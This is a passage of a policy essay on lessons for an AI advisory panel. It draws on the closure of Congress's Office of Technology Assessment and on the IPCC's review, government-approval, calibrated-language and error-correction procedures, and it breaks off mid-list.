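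This is close to Guston's argument that a boundary organization is more stable when it answers to both sides. It explains why an agency would behave neutrally, but a neutral agency can still have few people willing to defend it. Congress's three other support agencies, which Bimber also examined, all survived the 1990s.

| Agency | Main work for Congress | What happened in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
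| Office of Technology Assessment | Long studies of technology, mostly for committees | Closed in 1995 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Budget data and estimates of what bills would cost | Gained new duties in 1995 |
| Congressional Research Service | Answers to members' questions, mostly from existing research | Survived |
| General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits and evaluations of federal programs | Survived, but its headcount fell 39% from 1992 to 1998 |

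Unlike the agencies that survived it, the Office of Technology Assessment had a governing board split evenly between the parties. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had served on it since 1987, cited the board as an advantage over the GAO. He also noted that 58% of the office's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at the GAO.

Congress needed the surviving agencies for its routine work, which gave them an advantage over the technology office. On 22 June 1995, the House voted on whether to keep the technology office and then debated giving the Budget Office more money. According to the Congressional Record for the *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), the extra money was for work required by a new law. The law let members object to bills that imposed large costs on states without paying for them, and the Budget Office had to estimate whether a bill crossed the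 threshold. William Clinger, a Republican, proposed an extra $1.1 million for this. Vic Fazio, the Democrat leading the effort to save the technology office, thought the Budget Office needed at least $2.5 million, but he objected to Clinger's plan to take the money from a folklife center.

No comparable procedure depended on a technology assessment. An AI office might be safer if, for example, a committee had to get the office's estimate of a bill's effects before a vote. But the parties would then have more reason to fight over who ran the office.

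### How the office lost Republican support

Suspicion that the office served Democrats began early. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book about government waste, the reporter Donald Lambro wrote that the office's studies focused on the interests of Senator Ted Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and always agreed with his views.

The sharpest conflict concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the office published a background paper by Ash Carter, a professor who later became secretary of defense. Carter found that the shield would not work as first envisaged. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that year that at least one division of the office had put discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis, and accused Carter of disclosing sensitive information. The office's director asked three outside analysts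 to review the paper, and they commended it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. The office published further critical assessments in 1985 and 1988. By 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, was calling the office "obsessed" with proving Reagan wrong.

Blair, who worked there at the time, says the dispute was technical and did not stem from partisan bias. That may be true, but the way the office produced the paper made it harder to defend. Heritage thought the office's quality control was generally as careful as that of its sister agencies. It worried most about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, and it singled out the missile study. Republicans on the board could hardly vouch for a paper they had not reviewed. An AI office that rushed out a paper criticising a president's favourite project would run the same risk, even if every calculation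 in the paper was right.

Members of both parties also complained that reports arrived too late. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later said the reports often appeared well after Congress had decided. The office's defenders answered that it also gave briefings, testimony and shorter papers while its reports were in progress.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising smaller government. According to *On the Edge* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics, congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the legislative branch's $2.4 billion budget. The office cost $21.97 million a year and employed 190 people. The statute gave each party three House seats on the office's board, but it couldn't make the Speaker fill them. The new House never formally appointed its members, so the senators governed alone.

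Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and long-time board member, proposed cutting the office to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted his wording by 228 votes to 201 but then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213, as AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reported. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two Democrats who were still trying to vote, and the leaders agreed to a new vote the next day. This time the plan passed by 220 to 204, with support from about 30 Republicans, although the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it. The Congressional Research Service's history wrongly says that the plan failed.

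The Senate then rejected a similar proposal to save the office by 54 to 45, even though two Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, had co-sponsored it, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995). A committee of both chambers made the final decision to end the office. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that the committee agreed with Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, that the office was "a luxury".

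### Why Congress closed it

If perceived bias was the main reason for the closure, the Republicans who managed it should have said so at least some of the time. Ron Packard, who steered the bill through the House, instead praised the office's "good, solid professionals" and argued that other agencies duplicated their work. He may have said this out of politeness. Gingrich later called the staff largely liberal Democrats. *Science Policy Isn't Always About Science*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he also had an objection unrelated to party, which was that he wanted scientists to talk directly to members without staff in between. Still, the last big missile report was seven years old by 1995, and several prominent Republicans defended the office.

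Two of those defenders, Houghton and Grassley, had served on the office's board for years. Sharing control apparently did persuade some Republicans that the office was fair. But the board had room for only six Republicans at a time, in a Congress of 535 voting members, so the office could earn a good reputation among its board members and still be unfamiliar to nearly everyone who would vote on its survival.

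Blair considers this one of the main reasons for the closure. The office mostly served committee leaders. About a third of the members were new in 1995, and many of the new members didn't know what the office was. Blair's later book, *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (2021), proposes six tests of advice. The first three (authority, objectivity and independence) concern its credibility, and the others (relevance, usefulness and timeliness) concern whether it suits Congress. A new member in 1995 could have accepted that the office passed the first three and still seen no personal use for it.

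The remaining explanation is that Republican leaders needed an agency to close. Closing the office saved less than 1% of legislative spending, but it let them say they had abolished an entire agency. In *The Death of an Agency* (1998), Bimber argues that Congress chose the office because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency, and he calls the result "budget symbolism". The leaders' refusal to accept Houghton's compromise fits this account. His plan would have saved about a third of the money, so the dispute was over the other $15 million, roughly 0.6% of the legislative budget. But leaders who disliked the office would also have refused, so the refusal doesn't show whether their motive was symbolism or bias.

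Bimber's account seems the strongest, partly because it includes the agency's lack of a constituency. Republicans wanted a visible cut, and few members would miss OTA. The complaints about bias probably made the choice easier. The House split 213 to 214, so any of these causes could have changed enough votes to matter there, though the Senate result was less close.

### Replacements and revival

The House Appropriations Committee expected the GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and universities to take over any of the office's work that Congress still needed. Congress turned to the Academies more often at first, then returned to its earlier level. The Academies generally try to reach a consensus on what Congress should do, but many members of Congress would rather have a list of options. Mclaren reports in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When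 Making Policies?* that committees that had relied on the office also could not attract the same level of expert witnesses from research organizations.

The GAO began a technology assessment pilot in 2002 with a study of biometrics for border control. It had produced only seven assessments when Sadowski and Guston reviewed the field about 12 years later in *Technology Assessment in the USA*. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140. Duffany (2025) reported in *Bring back the OTA* that the agency had published close to 40 assessments between 2019 and September 2025, along with two-page explainers on subjects such as AI agents. Blair is not satisfied with this replacement because he thinks the GAO has not reproduced the old office's peer review or its access to outside advisers.

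Being part of a large agency makes the team harder to close as a symbolic gesture, but does not protect it from cuts to the whole agency. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, and the agency's head warned that it would have to reduce its investment in science and technology.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive the office just by funding it. A 2018 attempt failed in the House by 217 to 195, largely along party lines, according to Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). The following year the House approved $6 million, but the final law left the money out. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to update the office, and 50 Democrats and one Republican co-sponsored it. Later versions had 31 and then 11 House co-sponsors, all Democrats, although Thom Tillis, a Republican,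 backed the idea in the Senate. The office had more Republican support in the House in the year it closed than most attempts to revive it have had since. In 2019, a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration declined to evaluate a revival. One of its members doubted that Congress would sustain an office it had chosen not to fund for 25 years.

AI has given supporters of reviving the office a new argument. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new bill to revive the office and help lawmakers deal with AI. Funding the office under the old Act would restore the balanced board, but also the rule that ordinary members cannot request studies. The Act also forbids the office to run its own laboratories or test facilities. Unless Congress changed that, the office would probably have to depend on companies,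 other agencies or outside testers for evidence of what an AI model can do.

A rival proposal, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would write the GAO team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. That is about 40% of the technology office's 1995 budget, which was $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. The team would recruit specialists in AI and other fields, and at the start of each Congress it would tell every member which subjects it could analyse. This outreach addresses the old office's lack of support among ordinary members. But the head of the GAO would appoint the team's director after consulting committees, and the team would have no board with equal votes for Republicans and Democrats.

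The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members of Congress keep bringing it questions. Short answers for individual members would help, but writing them would take staff away from the long studies that a serious warning about AI might need.

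## How the IPCC reviews and approves its reports

Every member government of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can challenge every sentence of a report's summary before publication, whereas most members of Congress had no say in what the Office of Technology Assessment wrote. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Their three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. A full assessment usually takes five to seven years.

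The IPCC's "panel" consists of governments, which elect a bureau of climate experts to run each assessment. The scientists who write the reports work under that bureau. Much of the procedure is about how far governments can change what the scientists have written.

### From outline to final draft

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedure in Appendix A to the principles that govern its work. Before writing begins, a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether to produce the report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. A government that wants to keep a subject out of the report can try to do so at this stage.

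Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, but the working group's bureau chooses them and can add experts whom nobody nominated. It is supposed to aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions and of men and women, and some people new to the IPCC. According to a paper that the IPCC (2026) prepared for a review of its rules, it is unclear whether the working group's bureau or the IPCC's whole Bureau is responsible for choosing authors. It is strange to leave this open, since critics who allege bias are likely to ask first who picked the experts.

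The lead authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed research. Where a competing view has significant scientific support, they have to identify it and give the arguments for it. Outside experts then comment, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive this draft too, but only for information. The authors revise it and send a second draft to experts and governments, who have at least eight more weeks to comment. Each government sends a single set of comments, so its ministries have to settle their disagreements first.

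Each chapter has two to four review editors, who make sure the authors properly consider every substantive comment. They cannot be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. They cannot rewrite it either, because the lead authors remain responsible for the text. The authors consult them in preparing the final draft, and the review editors report in writing on how the review went. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the earlier drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a sceptic who sent in an objection, or anyone else, can look up how the authors answered it.

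This review takes a lot of work. By the IPCC's count, its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, including 36 review editors, and received 78,007 comments. Experts sent 23,462 on the first draft, experts and governments sent 51,387 on the second, and governments sent 3,158 on the final draft. That is almost 400 comments for each of the 198 authors who wrote the text. An AI panel could publish every comment and reply, as the IPCC does, but it would need enough staff to answer the comments.

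Shorter special reports go through the same stages. Governments decided in 2016 that they wanted one on cities, and they agreed on its outline in the summer of 2024. Experts had until mid-December 2025 to comment on the first draft, according to the IPCC's draft record of its meeting in Lima. The IPCC has scheduled the report's approval for March 2027, more than two and a half years after the outline was agreed and almost eleven years after the original decision.

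### Acceptance, adoption and approval

Governments endorse different parts of a report in different ways, and the IPCC has a separate word for each.

| Term | Which text | What governments do | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The full chapters | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | The lead authors |
| Adoption | The longer part of a synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings | Endorse it section by section | The authors, who make changes where governments find inconsistencies |
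| Approval | The Summary for Policymakers | Discuss and agree on it line by line | Governments and authors together |

The cover of a working group's full report must describe it as accepted by governments "but not approved in detail". A working group does approve its summary, and the full panel cannot then change the text, because every government could take part in the approval session.

The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary. They usually recruit two authors from each chapter to help, and look for people who can explain the science clearly to delegates (Hughes, 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). In the last two assessments, just 14 countries supplied 60% of these authors, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. Experts and governments comment on the summary along with the second draft of the full report, and governments comment again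 before the approval session.

During that session, delegates can propose changes, but the authors judge whether each change is consistent with the chapters. People at the IPCC say the authors "hold the pen". The Quaker United Nations Office, which attends as an observer, notes in *IPCC 58th Session* that the IPCC can refuse suggestions that challenge the integrity of the science.

After acceptance, authors may also change a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, as long as they list the changes in writing. In 2023 Saudi Arabia asked the authors to delete a sentence from the longer synthesis report because it had already been cut from the summary. An author replied that they had cut it from the summary only to save space. Switzerland added that the summary has to be based on the longer report, but the longer report doesn't have to match the summary.

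### Calibrated language

Scientists who write "likely" may mean anything from slightly better than even odds to nearly certain. IPCC authors therefore use *calibrated language*, fixed terms for confidence and probability that mean the same thing throughout a report, and have followed the same guidance note since 2010.

IPCC authors first rate the *evidence* for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the *agreement* among studies and experts as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose a *confidence* level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the least. The IPCC's guidance doesn't assign a fixed level to each combination in between, so authors use their judgment. They are supposed to report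 findings of low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they included them.

If they can also estimate a probability, they use a second scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

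A statement in the 2023 synthesis summary uses both ideas. It puts the chance that any single year up to 2030 will be more than 1.5°C warmer than the average for 1850–1900 at 40% to 60%, depending on which of five emissions scenarios the world follows, and it labels this "medium confidence". (The main record of the meeting has 50% as the lower figure, but the published summary has 40%.)

The claim is about single years, which can exceed 1.5°C of warming before the 20-year average that the IPCC uses to date its arrival. In most of the scenarios, that average reaches 1.5°C in the first half of the 2030s. A probability of 40% to 60% falls within "about as likely as not". "Medium confidence" describes how good the evidence and agreement behind that probability are, and doesn't lower it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has been handed an untested bent coin might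 both put heads at 50%, but the first person has far more reason for confidence in the number. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that warming did exceed 1.5°C in 2024, but one such year can't confirm or refute a probability near one half.

The IPCC states some findings without a qualifier because it treats them as facts. For example, its 2023 summary states that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming.

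*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu et al., 2012) found in an experiment that people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Their readings also varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. Printing the numbers beside the words brought people closer to the intended meaning, whatever their ideology. This is probably the easiest lesson to apply from the literature on the IPCC. A panel that wants both parties to take the same message from a warning could write "very likely (90–100%)" instead of "very likely".

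Officially, governments cannot bargain over confidence levels. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label in 2023 and India asked to delete the sentence, the chair reminded them that the qualifiers were the authors' responsibility.

### Consensus and recorded dissent

Governments nearly failed to agree on the IPCC's first overall synthesis, in 1990. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted to include possible benefits to agriculture, and some developing countries refused to join a consensus. A diplomat quoted by Hughes said the meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most of the delegates on the podium shouting at each other. Environmental groups and fossil fuel lobbyists could also suggest wording until, during the next assessment, a co-chair asked them to leave the discussion to governments.

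In 1991 the governments agreed to do their best to reach consensus and, where they couldn't, to explain the differing views and record them on request. Nobody votes on wording. If delegates disagree about a sentence, the chair can set it aside while the interested countries meet in a small informal "huddle" or a larger contact group. In 2023, the chair generally had a richer and a poorer country run a contact group together, such as Denmark and Tanzania, or Norway and Brazil. An American panel could have a Democrat and a Republican run its contact groups together.

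The chair can also record an objection and move on, but the objector may refuse. In 2023, Brazil wanted text the authors had added on electric vehicles to be either removed or balanced with a sentence on biofuels. The chair offered to put Brazil's comment in the minutes. Brazil called that insufficient, and the authors added a sentence on sustainable biofuels from an earlier approved summary. When the United States opposed a figure on investment in the longer report, it accepted having its objection recorded, and the figure stayed in.

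Scientists have a different way to dissent. Lead authors must record in the report any scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Review editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. These rules matter for credibility because a minority that finds its argument in the report has less reason to claim suppression. But the authors still decide which minority views are valid, so a critic whose view they leave out is unlikely to find the rules reassuring.

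*Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) describes a dispute over whether the official minutes should attribute statements to specific countries. Germany, France, Belgium and Chile wanted them to, Saudi Arabia objected to naming anyone, and the panel put off approving the minutes of two earlier meetings.

### What governments changed in 2023

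The public knows what happens in these closed sessions mainly because a reporting service, Earth Negotiations Bulletin, attends them. Its *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) covers the approval of the most recent synthesis report in Interlaken, Switzerland, almost sentence by sentence.

Some proposed changes failed. India asked to delete a sentence stating that carbon dioxide concentrations were higher than at any time in at least two million years, because it gave policymakers nothing to act on. The proposal had almost no support, nineteen countries objected, and the sentence stayed. France wanted to add a figure showing how emissions lead to warming. Fifteen countries supported it, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and the figure was left out. The draft survived in both cases, which suggests that the people who write it have more power than the phrase "government approval"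 implies.

Elsewhere the wording became softer. Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted the summary to state that solar and wind electricity was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The governments approved a sentence from the authors that left out solar and wind and stated only that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones.

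Saudi Arabia also got one of the most important findings qualified. The draft stated that the carbon dioxide expected from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure would exceed what the world could still emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. The approved version limits this claim to infrastructure "without additional abatement", such as equipment to capture the carbon. Germany thought the addition was policy-prescriptive, while the authors called the text balanced. It is hard to say whether the change weakened the finding. The condition is accurate, since capturing the carbon would lower the emissions, and an honest broker might well have included it. But it also makes fossil fuels seem to have more of a future, at least to readers who don't know how little carbon capture exists.

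Other governments used the same session to make the text stronger or more complete:

- Germany, Denmark and others got wording on the large contribution that solar and wind can make to cutting emissions.
- India and several other developing countries got the share of historical emissions from before 1990 (58%) printed alongside the share since then (42%), which makes the responsibility of the countries that industrialized first easier to see.
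- After a long dispute over how far emissions must fall, China opposed keeping the 2035 projections in a footnote but then proposed a table with all the numbers, and the authors agreed.

The session ended 49 hours late. Most delegates from developing countries had left by then, and at one point on the last day nobody from Africa remained. The remaining delegates informally agreed not to change the text unless they had to, because changes seemed unfair to those who had left. Their absence mattered because the process derives its legitimacy from including every government. One participant pointed out that the simplest remedy would be to schedule enough days.

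### Commitment and dilution

Supporters of government approval think it is worth this trouble because it commits governments to the findings. A minister cannot easily dismiss a summary that the ministry's own delegation approved line by line. The 2023 record offers some support for this, since delegates repeatedly defended sentences by saying that governments had already approved them in an earlier summary. When Saudi Arabia asked to remove "adverse" from a reference to the effects of climate change, Denmark and Chile replied that the wording had already been approved, and the word stayed. Saudi Arabia used the same argument to defend earlier wording on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

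This fits Guston's argument for answering to both sides, but approval commits only governments. An American delegation speaks for the administration in office. The other party, which may be in power two years later, hasn't approved the report and loses nothing by rejecting it. For credibility across parties, the Office of Technology Assessment's board, split between the parties, was a better model than the IPCC, even though the office no longer exists. An AI panel that copied line-by-line approval would need members of both parties to take part.

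Critics focus on how government approval weakens the reports. Hughes notes that even though the authors judge the proposed changes, sentences can become vaguer or disappear. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* cites an investigation which found that Argentina and Brazil had successfully opposed a draft report's passage on the benefits of eating less meat. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter of the 2014 report on cutting emissions, complained publicly that governments had removed about three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation, cutting whatever made any one government uncomfortable.

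These examples drew attention because they were bad. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) examined the revisions more systematically in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, so deletion is not the usual result. A longer summary can still be weaker if most of the additions are qualifications.

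The IPCC's defenders also reply that governments cannot change the science itself. The material Stavins wanted in the summary was still in his chapter, which governments had accepted only as a whole. This protects the scientific record, and a journalist or an opposition politician can compare the two documents and ask why a finding was left out. It does less to protect the message that most people receive. Hughes reports that authors expect almost nobody except reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter.

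### A bias toward caution

Leaving the chapters to scientists doesn't help if they are too cautious, and Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that they often are. They reviewed comparisons of past projections with later outcomes and found that IPCC assessments had underestimated important changes more often than they had overestimated them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it comes from the norms of science, which reward restraint and make scientists more afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a real danger.

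Sea level is the best-known example of an IPCC underestimate. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea because it didn't think the models could handle it. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf et al., 2012) found that the sea had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. It also found that the IPCC's temperature projections were about right. The evidence therefore shows that the IPCC has underestimated some effects, but not that it generally does so. The IPCC also famously overestimated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt.

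The way authors phrase a finding can also make it cautious. The 2023 summary expresses medium confidence that a major system of Atlantic currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100. A Quaker observer group protested that this didn't make policymakers aware enough of what might be coming, and Tanzania and the United States both asked what the sentence meant. Their confusion is understandable, because "medium confidence" that something won't happen sounds comforting but leaves a lot of room for doubt about a disaster, and it isn't a probability anyone could plan around. A sentence expressing medium confidence that an AI model will not escape its operators' control would have the same problem.

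The 2021 report on the physical science handled a similar problem better. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. It labelled this low confidence and explained that the uncertainty came from how ice sheets behave. Governments approved it line by line. Apparently, a report that needs consensus and government approval can still warn about an unlikely catastrophe if its authors decide to include it and say how weak the evidence is.

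### Delay

Consensus also gives governments control over timing. The 2023 summary could draw only on reports that the IPCC had already reviewed, so its science was at least a few years old at publication. That delay is tolerable for climate change, but it would make a report on frontier AI close to useless, since developers may replace a model within months.

The delay has been even worse for the seventh assessment. Its lead authors first met jointly in Paris in December 2025, as the IPCC (2025) had announced, but governments still haven't agreed on when they should finish. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that talks in Addis Ababa in October 2026 were the sixth in a row to fail to settle this. Many countries want all three main reports in time for the "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia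 and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

The case for the later dates is reasonable. The IPCC did not choose the authors until August 2025, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) notes that finishing for the stocktake would leave them less than three years, which would be unprecedented. Supporters of a slower pace also argue that setting the date by the stocktake would politicize the science. Delegates in Addis Ababa got as far as four possible timetables, two ending in the autumn of 2028 and two in 2029. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying reports that could help save lives.

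The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. Governments met again online in the first week of December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they agreed on a 2027 budget just before the money would have run out, but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

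The IPCC needs consensus to set its publication dates, so a government that expects an unwelcome report can withhold its agreement to a date. This is easier than arguing over the wording of a finding. A panel on AI could avoid this problem by fixing its publication dates in its founding rules and requiring consensus to change them.

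## The IPCC's errors, its reform and its standing in American politics

Governments argue over the IPCC's wording and timetable as part of its process, but the attacks that hurt its public reputation came mostly from outsiders who questioned its honesty. The main attacks began in 1996, 2009 and 2010, and only the last was about a false statement in an IPCC report.

### The 1995 chapter

In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second report on the physical science. They agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist who led the chapter behind that sentence, then revised the chapter in response to comments from governments and reviewers. He also cut a concluding section because the other chapters had none. Some of the deleted text had stressed doubt, including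 the statement that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for fossil fuel companies and other industries, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that the rules required him to take account of the comments, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

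The IPCC's leaders backed Santer. But its rules were vague about changes made after a government meeting, and anyone who compared the two versions could see that doubts had disappeared but not why. The IPCC has since added review editors, and authors now have to list such changes in writing. Such a list probably wouldn't have satisfied Seitz, but everyone else could have used it to check his accusation.

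### The emails from East Anglia

In November 2009, a few weeks before UN climate talks in Copenhagen, someone copied more than a thousand emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and put them online. Several of the scientists in the emails had written parts of IPCC reports. Much of the press coverage concerned a "trick" that Phil Jones, the unit's director, had used in drawing a graph for a non-IPCC publication.

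Two other messages were more damaging to the IPCC. In 2004 Jones wrote that he and a fellow author would keep two papers out of the next report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is", though the report eventually cited both. In 2008 he asked a colleague to delete emails about that report. A British inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, concluded in 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt but that they had not been open enough.

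That finding clears the science, but Jones's email still points to a weakness. IPCC authors decide which minority views to include, and Jones had told a friend that he meant to abuse that power.

### How the glacier date got through

The Asia chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change wrongly gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, and the claim went back to a 1999 interview, according to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*. The Indian glaciologist Vijay Raina thought the glaciers would need more than 300 years to melt substantially.

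The IPCC had kept every review comment and reply, so it was possible to find out what went wrong. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by a body that the world's science academies set up, reconstructs the sequence. Six experts read the passage in the first draft, and none criticized it. Two of the 12 expert comments on the second draft did challenge the claim:

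- David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University, noticed that the next sentence had the glaciers shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, which they could hardly do if they had disappeared. The authors left the text alone and noted that they had "missed to clarify this one".
- Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they couldn't get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version.

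The chapter's authors had already broken the rules by not checking the WWF report properly. The review could still have caught the error, but it failed when the authors responded to comments. The review editors should have insisted on a proper answer to Fowler but did not. In their defence, the chapter had received 882 comments on the first draft and 671 on the second.

Government review worked better. India's government called the claim in the draft Summary for Policymakers "very drastic" and asked for it to be supported with a reference or deleted. The authors cut the passage, and the date never reached the approved summary. A government had objected to a false alarm that the experts had let through, although critics usually blame governments for weakening IPCC reports.

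### The first response

India's government published Raina's findings in November 2009. Oneindia (2010) reported on 9 January that Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, had called them "voodoo science" and complained that they had not been peer-reviewed. The IPCC's own claim rested on a report from a campaign group. Murari Lal, a lead author of the chapter, "outright rejected" the criticism.

In a statement on 20 January, the IPCC (2010) first quoted a different passage about glaciers and called it "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". It then conceded that a paragraph elsewhere relied on "poorly substantiated estimates". MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) treated this as an admission, but the InterAcademy Council pointed out that the IPCC had neither called the date an error nor promised a correction. The statement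 also came more than a month after the mistake had become widely known. The IPCC's leaders blamed the delay partly on a vacancy in the top communications job and partly on the disbanding of the team behind the 2007 report.

Pachauri told reporters that the date might have "genuinely alarmed" some people but had also made them more aware of the threat to the glaciers. Critics could easily quote that remark as evidence that the IPCC exaggerated for effect. The climate researcher Mike Hulme found Pachauri's reaction perhaps the most remarkable part of the affair. John Sauven of Greenpeace and the journalist George Monbiot, who both wanted strong action on climate change, called for Pachauri to resign. The original mistake was one paragraph in a 938-page volume, and an immediate correction might have kept the story small.

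### The 2010 review and what the IPCC changed

In March 2010, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC. The council's committee of 12 took evidence from more than 400 people and reported in August. It heard from critics, including Roger Pielke Jr. and John Christy, a climate scientist known for his scepticism. This mattered because science academies can appear too close to a scientific panel to review it impartially.

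The committee examined the IPCC's procedures, not climate science, and found the process "successful overall". It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence, such as a possible 50% fall in African crop yields by 2020. This claim and the glacier date both exaggerated the danger, and because they appeared in the same volume, they looked like a pattern.

Governments adopted many of the reforms at a May 2011 session in Abu Dhabi, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) covers. By June 2012 the IPCC considered its response to the review complete, although it had not done everything the committee wanted.

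| What the review recommended | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee with three independent members, some from outside climate science | Created the committee, but gave only IPCC leaders a vote |
| An elected executive director | Kept an appointed head of its secretariat |
| One term for the chair and the working groups' co-chairs | Set a limit of one term, but let governments allow a second |
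| Stricter rules on unpublished sources, and a label on each one | Restricted the sources, but dropped the label |
| Stronger review editors | Issued new guidance and allowed up to four per chapter |
| A conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| A communications strategy, with rules on who speaks for the IPCC | Adopted one in 2012 |

The IPCC (2011) decisions on governance applied the term limit only from the next election, so it didn't affect Pachauri. The lack of outsiders on the executive committee probably mattered more. The reviewers wanted them there to make the committee more credible and independent, and someone with no stake in the chapter might have told Pachauri to stop dismissing criticism of it as "voodoo science."

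The new rules on sources (IPCC 2011) exclude blogs, social media and broadcasts, and generally exclude newspapers and magazines. They still allow reports from "international and other organizations" if the authors check their quality. A WWF report could therefore be cited today, and the reference list would no longer note that it lacked peer review. Banning all sources without peer review would have been impractical, because journal articles made up only 36% of the references in the IPCC's 2001 volume on cutting emissions. An AI panel would face the same difficulty, since much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them, but it could at least label the sources that lack peer review.

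### The error protocol

The IPCC's procedure for correcting mistakes covers errors of fact that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add later research or reopen a judgement. For an error in a chapter, the IPCC (2013) version works like this:

1. The secretariat sends the claim to the current co-chairs of the relevant working group. They and their bureau can close the case at this point only if they reach a consensus that it needs no action.
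2. Otherwise, the co-chairs ask the chapter's coordinating lead authors whether the text is wrong.
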